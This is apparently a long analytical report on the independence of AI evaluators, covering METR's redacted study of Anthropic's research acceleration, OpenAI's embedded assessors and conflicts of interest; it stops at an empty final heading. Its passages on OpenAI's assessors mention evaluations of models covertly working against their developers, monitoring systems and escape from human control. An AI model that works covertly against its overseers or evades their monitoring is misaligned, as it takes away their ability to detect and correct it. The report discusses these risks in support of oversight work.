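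## Control without payment: access, time and the right to redact

An evaluator that refuses a company's money may still need its models, its data, its employees' time and its permission to publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for working out how much control such an evaluator has. It is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence.

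### Designing a test and running it

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power over a test. Design authority is control over what to test, how to score it and who writes up the findings. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and models that the test needs. Access refers to the terms on which evaluators get those resources, and adequacy to whether the resources are good enough for the job. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the test without anyone else's approval.

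In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in a joint test of AI agents by an international network of government institutes. It could add a local concern to the test, but the published record shows no right to rerun the test on a newer model. Kenyan staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated material in Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. But Singapore and the UK led the exercise, a lead institute ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring used that institute's tools.

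The automated judges that marked the answers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot the errors in Kiswahili but did not control the judges. Adan and colleagues cannot show that this division of work caused the errors.

As far as the records show, neither Kenya nor Canada ran a model in any of the network's three published exercises, so Kenya's relative poverty doesn't fully explain why it didn't. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

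Adan and colleagues also rated the independence of twelve African evaluation projects. African researchers designed the Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench tests but relied on outside providers to run them, and all three were rated "partial". Only two projects were rated "high". Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of chip time, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. The South African project SAfriSenti used university hardware and rented cloud computers, with no outside funding. Independence can be quite cheap, at least for small tests of models that the evaluator can run itself.

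No project with design authority alone rated above partial. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their classification of resources is more useful. They count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own, since the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but a provider's free credits as only partly the evaluator's.

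Adan and colleagues have not yet applied PAAI to third-party evaluators in rich countries, such as METR, though they plan to. Under their rules, METR's free tokens would count as partly its own, and a developer would hold all the authority over its own unreleased models. METR's independence would be partial at best whenever it assessed those models, no matter how strict its donation policy was.

### Paying customers and Claude Fable 5

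An evaluator could avoid asking for favours by testing only publicly sold models. In June 2026 several tried this with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but could not fully test it. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter described the problem in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Anthropic's software screened every prompt to Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Fable 5 refused flagged prompts sent through the interface that most evaluators use, and the evaluator could count the refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8.

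Vals AI, a testing firm, published scores both ways. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 fell to 94th place with 55.56%. Assuming that both scores come from the same run,

93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 percentage points

is the share of the whole test that Opus 4.8 got right on Fable 5's behalf. Fable 5 must have refused at least that many questions. It therefore answered at most 62.38% of the test, and got at least 55.56 / 62.38 = 89% of those questions right. The higher score credits Fable 5 with another model's answers, and the lower one treats refusals as ignorance.

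The effect depended heavily on the subject. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before its launch, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index. The company included those answers in the published score of 64.9, the highest of any model. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, but its combined score with Opus 4.8 was 22.0%.

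The combined score may be useful for choosing a product, since customers also get Opus 4.8's answers. But assessing how dangerous Fable 5 would be without its safeguards requires a version without the filters, which only Anthropic can supply. Anthropic can also adjust the filters at any time, so a later change in score may not reflect a change in the model's abilities.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The foundation did not want to hand over its private questions. By the time DeepLearning.AI described these problems, Anthropic had withdrawn the model from circulation.

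### Changing terms at Anthropic

Evaluators who work directly with a developer can see much more, but the developer sets conditions. Anthropic's conditions for METR varied considerably within about two months.

In September, METR (2026) published a summary of the tests it ran, without payment, on Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October and was a short review based on a single internal document. METR published its much larger study of Anthropic's research in November.

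| METR's work, 2026 | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's data; ten business days of access to the model | Review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Block publication or redact any part |
| Research acceleration, November | About eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data | Redact any non-public information |

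Anthropic's right to block the October review was the strongest of these powers, but Anthropic allowed publication and redacted nothing. In November it had a narrower right and used it far more. This makes sense because a short review of one document contains few secrets, and as METR gets deeper access, it learns more that Anthropic doesn't want competitors to read.

In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a six-member METR team, which received company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

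Dependence on access has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report's claims about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. Anthropic still gave METR more access later in the year. This one example can't show what METR might have left out of other reviews, but it suggests that a critical review doesn't automatically end the relationship.

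### METR's estimate

For the November study, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

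*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

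Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted separate trends to the scores before and after October 2025 and compared the slopes.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier trend | Months of earlier progress made in 12 months |
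|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising | 24 (16 to 36) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed. If a benchmark has many tasks of similar difficulty, for example, a small improvement could let a model pass a lot of them at once. Changing this assumption produces the range from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic barely sped up, to 2.9. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

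METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The AECI may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, assuming the contributions can be added together.

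### What a reader can check

Anyone can try other trend lines on METR's published graph. The LessWrong user dprkay did this in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), with help from Claude Opus 5.5. A one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the points quite well.

The graph also contains information that had not been public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and no lasting acceleration. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the single-jump explanation fits much less well, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Readers have to accept Anthropic's scores for those models because no outsider can test them.

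Readers can check much less of METR's reasoning about causes. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. The redactions include measurements from the research process, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

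The redactions also limit what METR's own staff can see. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls the study the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the unredacted text. The parts Anthropic removed included the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration.

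Cotra did try one check. If computing power grows no faster than before, then doubling the overall rate of progress requires research methods to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers need both their own labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the improvement:

required labour speed-up = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

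Cotra then raises the figure to about 10 because new improvements become harder to find. Anthropic employees gave a similar average, 12, when asked how much faster the best internal model made them. But they answered by emoji vote in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. As recently as April, employees had put the speed-up for coding at 4 times in the company's own staff survey, and outside forecasters suspected that even that was too high. The agreement with Cotra's calculation therefore only weakly supports METR's estimate.

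Private evidence matters most when a result is close to a threshold. According to Cotra, one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97.

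METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the result was so close.

### Anthropic's case for redaction

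Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster.

The argument is reasonable but incomplete. If Anthropic published which research methods were working, competitors would probably copy them, and Anthropic has publicly called for the industry to slow down. The redactions also don't seem designed to hide bad news, since METR was free to publish an alarming conclusion and Anthropic broadly agrees with it. But a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November, might benefit if investors believed its models were improving twice as fast. Without seeing the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell whether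 every redaction was necessary or whether the remaining text gives a fair picture.

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but that it did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He set a deadline of 11 December.

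Byrne's argument is stronger. Giving more people access creates some risk of a leak, but Anthropic had already trusted a small nonprofit with the same information. A committee of MPs might struggle to interpret training data, so it would probably need technical advisers. A second team of evaluators, bound by the same confidentiality, could also check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend on a single team that needs Anthropic's goodwill for its next study. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

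Personal interests can complicate that trust. During the project, one METR team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work.

In September, before METR published its study, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, whereas an accountant checking a company's cash balance at least knows what a correct answer looks like. METR had to decide what to measure as well as what the results meant, so other researchers have more reason to want to see its evidence.

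### OpenAI's outside assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators and give them the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

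OpenAI says each assessor's access depends on what its evaluation needs. This can include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. OpenAI also says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. But the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, and other critics objected to the restrictions on access.

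When an evaluator with an employee's access finds something unexpected, they can often follow it up immediately, whereas an evaluator with an agreed list of resources has to ask for more. The company then learns what the evaluator is looking for and can refuse. An employee's access also has limits, but it doesn't depend on predicting which records will matter.

Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, whether the models do so in tests or have tried to during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain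 how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also agreed to publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can't publish the claim, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against errors and casual remarks, but it also gives OpenAI a good deal of control over facts that only its employees know.

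**METR** plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, but only within that run and the agreed access. The second would examine OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models, but the agreement on it is only preliminary. In PAAI's terms, METR has considerable design authority over the first assessment, but OpenAI still holds the infrastructure.

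**Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will send researchers to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though it will also publish what it learns along the way. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is closer to consultancy than to an outside review. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

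Transluce is the fourth assessor. OpenAI says that all the initial work focuses on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use.

The terms Mowshowitz quotes for Apollo, Goodfire and METR do not mention fees. METR refuses company money, but Transluce's policy allows paid evaluations. Even if OpenAI pays none of them, it decides how long their access lasts. If Apollo's four months began when OpenAI signed the agreements, its access will end in mid-March 2027, and it will need OpenAI's permission to test the next model.

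## What counts as independent

Knowing who pays an evaluator doesn't settle whether it is independent, because it can take a company's money and still publish a damning report, or refuse the money and still need the company's permission. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, has tried to settle the question with a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent third-party evaluation. METR, Transluce and SecureBio (a nonprofit that tests whether AI could help someone cause a biological disaster) have started to use it.

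### Three definitions

AEF-1 is mainly about control. The company whose system is being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist adds specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes these clauses to criticise them in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

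AEF-1 allows evaluators to accept a fee. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests and takes no money from others, and it discloses the arrangement in every public report. It never accepts payment that depends on the results. A company can read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but it has no authority to remove an unfavourable finding.

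The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, is stricter. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several organisations that would get work from it. It says no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or offer it a reward that depends on its findings. Companies could redact only to protect intellectual property, security, privacy and a few similar interests, and only for a limited time. Evaluators would also need funding that continues even if they report unfavourable findings.

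Accenture might satisfy AEF-1 by making the right disclosures, but its joint business with Anthropic breaks the letter's rule on other commercial work. METR's November study of Anthropic has a different problem. METR gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's summary of the terms gives no end date for the redactions.

Under METR's conflict of interest policy, staff write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes this test with approval. The test can catch conflicts that nobody thought to put on a checklist, such as an old friendship, but METR has to guess how an outsider would react.

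METR could instead measure the reaction by giving one group of readers a report and another group the same report with a full account of the conflicts, then asking both groups whether they trust it. With about 390 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust from 60% to 50%. The result wouldn't replace judgment, because some readers would overreact to harmless ties or dismiss serious ones. But it would be better than an evaluator's guess about its own reputation.

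### Bak-Coleman's argument

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has mapped the links between AI companies, charities and evaluators, doubts that the Forum's members would pass METR's test. The argument runs as follows:

1. Wealthy investors hold stakes in AI companies.
2. The same investors fund the charities that fund evaluators.
3. Staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.
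4. Therefore the evaluators are not meaningfully independent.

The conclusion also depends on ties of this kind being strong enough to bias an evaluator or to make a sensible reader doubt it. Bak-Coleman supports this with comparisons. Few people would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to monitor BP and Shell if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded it. A real example is the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which the tobacco company Philip Morris funded.

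The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. Philip Morris itself was paying, whereas most of the charitable money in AI evaluation comes from people who own shares in AI companies and can have other aims, including preventing a disaster. But Bak-Coleman is arguing about legitimacy as well as actual influence. If the public would not accept such an arrangement in the oil industry, evaluators need to explain why the public should accept it in AI.

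### The donors' shares

Three investors in Anthropic's first large funding round have since paid for organisations that measure AI. Anthropic announced the $124 million round in May 2021 and named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also took part.

| Donor | Role in Anthropic's 2021 round | Money for AI measurement |
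|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, with Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving | Investor | $47.8 million to Epoch AI; grants to the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI Incident Database and AI Impacts' surveys |
| Jaan Tallinn, directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances | Lead investor | $1.25 million to Epoch AI; part of the cost of AI Impacts' surveys |
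| Eric Schmidt, through Schmidt Sciences | Investor | Grants to METR and Epoch AI, with no amount listed for Epoch |

An investment in 2021 does not show what the investor owns now. In a polemical social media post, Bass (2026) alleges that the Good Ventures Foundation, through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, holds Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. That figure needs checking against the foundation's filings. The size of Tallinn's current holding is also hard to establish.

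Of the evaluators, Epoch AI has the strongest link to these donors, with nearly all its itemised donations coming from Coefficient Giving. METR's link is less direct, as its donor list does not include Coefficient Giving. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the donor meant the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof. METR also began inside the Alignment Research Center, another Coefficient Giving grantee.

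Defenders of these donors often reply that some of them have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, as Bak-Coleman expects them to. This is a good answer to a charge of greed, since the donors can no longer spend the profits on themselves. But the charity's budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's value until it sells the shares.

Bass goes further and claims that METR can't afford to harm Anthropic. If the $7.7 billion figure is right and a damning report cut Anthropic's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $385 million. If it gives away 5% of its assets each year, its annual grants would fall by about $19 million, spread over every cause it supports. An evaluator that received 2% of those grants would lose about $385,000 a year. METR raised $71 million in commitments in six months, so a loss of that size is a weak reason to suppress a finding. An evaluator could lose much more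 by displeasing a donor than from a fall in Anthropic's share price.

Charities have conflict of interest rules for their own staff. According to the summary of Open Philanthropy's policy, written before the organization became Coefficient Giving, lawyers review the ties to possible grantees that staff disclose. Depending on the conflict, the staff member may have to tell the people who approve the grant, accept an independent reviewer or withdraw. These steps can stop someone from funding a friend, but they don't change what the funders own.

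Editorial control protects an evaluator more directly. A donor who gives general support and has no say over publication can't edit a finding, whatever shares the donor owns. Most of Epoch's money from Coefficient Giving came on these terms. But an evaluator still has to think about its next grant, so several donors with different interests would protect it better than one generous donor who promises not to interfere.

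### People who change sides

Staff moves are easy to confirm, often from the organisations' own websites. Bak-Coleman's main example is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Hedley now heads Guidelight, which works on AI standards. Gyges points to Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

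METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. That comparison is harsh but useful, because accountants treat a close relationship as a conflict even when nobody can show that it changed the audit.

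Banning former employees would exclude people who have trained large models and know where problems tend to go unnoticed. Cooling-off periods are a compromise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend them for moves in both directions between companies and auditors. They also want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The paper's many co-authors, who did not all endorse every claim, include staff of METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, so these evaluators almost certainly know about the proposals.

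**Recent employees.** AEF-1's checklist question covers people who work for a company while evaluating it, so someone who resigned last month can truthfully answer "no". Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and then contributed to its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among other companies. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job. Cunningham's own website mentions the move, but a reader of the risk report would have had to look for it.

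Past consulting raises the same issue. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people too effectively, and contributed to the safety document for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that tested GPT-4o. The two subjects differ, but a reader would probably want to know about the earlier work. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and a similar question in AEF-1 would have covered both cases with very little extra effort.

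The METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic during the November study never worked for both organisations at once. METR therefore answered "no" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, but it disclosed the talks separately and had a colleague review the work. The disclosure and review count in METR's favour, though a less scrupulous evaluator could complete the checklist without mentioning the offer.

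Disclosure may not be enough here. Under the American accountants' code of conduct, an auditor who is considering a job with a client must leave that client's audit until the matter is over. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, so removing one full-time person would have cut its labour by about 40%. Recusal is harder for a small team, but the conflict is just as serious. An evaluator could plan for this by training a substitute before the work starts and asking staff to report any job talks immediately.

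**Goodfire at OpenAI.** Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. AEF-1's rule on control covers only the company under test, so it would not bar even a competitor from holding a controlling stake in the evaluator. If Anthropic still owns its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them. The open letter's rule covers ownership by any frontier AI company but does not specify whether a small stake counts. Anthropic's own definition of independence rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess, whereas here an AI company may own shares in the evaluator.

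There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Anthropic was one of several investors in a $50 million funding round. OpenAI also has some influence, because it reportedly considered buying Goodfire for $5 billion. Goodfire's staff could therefore have financial reasons to please either company.

Bak-Coleman suggests a precedent from American heart specialists. On the committees that write their treatment guidelines, a member with ties to a drug's competitor may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, Goodfire could help OpenAI debug its training runs while another assessor judged whether those runs were safe. The arrangement may already be close to this, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. It would become a problem if OpenAI cited Goodfire's presence as proof that outsiders had approved its models.

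### What payment does in other fields

These cases show that AI evaluators have conflicts of interest, but not how much those conflicts change their findings. Other fields have better data on this. Bak-Coleman cites *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, which collects and assesses medical evidence. In the 2017 edition, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor.

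Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that a product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor can still tilt a study by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or by writing a generous conclusion. Conclusions agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies than in others, with a ratio of 0.83. An AI company could similarly tilt an evaluation by choosing an easy benchmark or a flattering comparison, even if the evaluator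 ran every test correctly.

The main objection is that nobody assigns sponsors to studies at random. Companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work, so part of the gap may come from choosing good candidates. The data on harms were also too imprecise to show a difference, with a ratio of 1.37 and an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Lundh and colleagues could not combine the sizes of treatment effects because the papers reported them in such different ways, so the review shows how often sponsored studies are favourable but not how much they exaggerate those effects.

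A change in who paid for bond ratings comes closer to an experiment. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings of corporate bonds until 1974, when it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already made the change. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

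While investors were paying S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After issuers began paying instead, S&P's ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit, where an agency would have most to gain from being generous. A general improvement in companies' finances is an unlikely explanation, since Moody's was rating the same bonds.

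Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. Mandel (2020) argues that investors have biases too, in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a defence of the present system from the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank. Investors gain from a cautious rating when a bond is issued, because it lowers the price and raises the yield. S&P's ratings may therefore have been too harsh before 1974, in which case charging issuers made them more accurate.

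Mandel also looks at how ratings from 2006 held up during the financial crisis. By 2016, 22% of the residential mortgage securities with the best ratings had defaulted, compared with 82% of those below investment grade. The agencies had ranked the securities in the right order, but an agency that inflated every rating by the same amount would have done so too. On S&P's published scale, a bond with the top rating should survive a downturn as bad as the Great Depression, which is hard to reconcile with a 22% default rate.

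Mandel's best point is that most bond buyers want ratings from more than one agency, which makes it less useful for an issuer to find a single generous one. A study that Mandel quotes found that, below the top grade, losses on mortgage securities were much higher when only one agency had rated them. Another found that investors recognised inflated ratings and demanded higher yields. Similarly, a second evaluator might make AI tests more credible than further disclosures from the first would. Only METR has seen the evidence behind its estimate of Anthropic's progress, and readers have no market price to show how far to discount that estimate.

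All this evidence is about customers who pay for a verdict. It applies more to the Accenture arrangement, in which Anthropic funds its own evaluator, according to Stanciuc, than to METR, which refuses company money. It applies even less to donors who own shares.

### When evaluators criticise their hosts

Evaluators that depend on a developer for access can still publish criticism of it, as METR did in its review of the research section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that this argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all the work itself. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no".

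METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published a second review that anticipated the changes. But it advised readers to refer to the original review, which shows what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

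The criticism had limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through earlier work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

In October, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its section on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from the company, and did not alter their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known the review existed. Counting critical reviews therefore can't show how often companies suppress them.

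In medicine, researchers partly address this problem by registering many trials before they start, so that others can notice when the results never appear. AI evaluators could publish a short notice at the start of each assessment, naming the company, the subject and the expected date. If the company then vetoed publication, readers would at least know that a report was missing. To address a company's concern about revealing an unreleased model, the evaluator could withhold the model's name until release.

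### Donors who fear AI

Critics of AI evaluators also have the opposite worry, that donors who give because AI alarms them may reward organisations that find alarming things. Bass combines this with the complaint about shares, arguing that the same fortune pays both for warnings about AI and for the evaluators who would help to regulate it. The ties to effective altruism that Curi described matter because the movement's donors have long treated AI as a possible catastrophe.

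METR's published work doesn't fit very well with the suspicion that it wants to protect Anthropic or that it wants to alarm its own donors. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. Its November review of Anthropic's August risk report was just as mixed.

But on some questions both biases would favor the same answer. A donor with Anthropic shares would be glad to hear that its models are powerful and well controlled, while a donor who fears AI might find it more important to fund someone who thinks they are powerful and badly controlled. METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress twice as fast as before would suit both donors. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but METR's claims about capability need an outside check more than anything else it publishes, and in this case Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

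Past predictions could reveal a bias towards alarm. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 forecasts of how capable AI will be, and 15 or more turn out too high. If errors in either direction were equally likely and the forecasts were independent, this would happen only about 2% of the time. But one mistaken assumption can make several forecasts wrong, so 20 forecasts about the same trend would be much weaker evidence than 20 about different things. It would also help to know whether evaluators with other kinds of donors made the same mistakes.

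Researchers could use blinding, as in medical trials, to look for favouritism towards a company. They would take records of misbehaviour by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, remove the names and other obvious clues, and ask one group of evaluators to rate how serious each case is. A second group would rate the same records with the names left in. If evaluators whose donors own Anthropic shares were more lenient towards its models only when they could see the name, that would be good evidence of bias. Some models have a recognisable style, so the researchers would also have to ask the blinded group to guess the company.

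## How errors in a few sources pass into summaries and forecasts

Most people learn what METR or Epoch AI found from a forecast, an annual report or a news story, whose writer chose which numbers to use and which warnings to leave out. Weak data can lead to a wrong conclusion in at least four ways. A writer may take missing data as a sign that there is no risk, or mistake a change in data collection for a trend. Readers may mistake several publications that repeat one source for independent confirmation. Or a summary may omit the uncertainty that the source stated.

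### Missing data read as absence of risk

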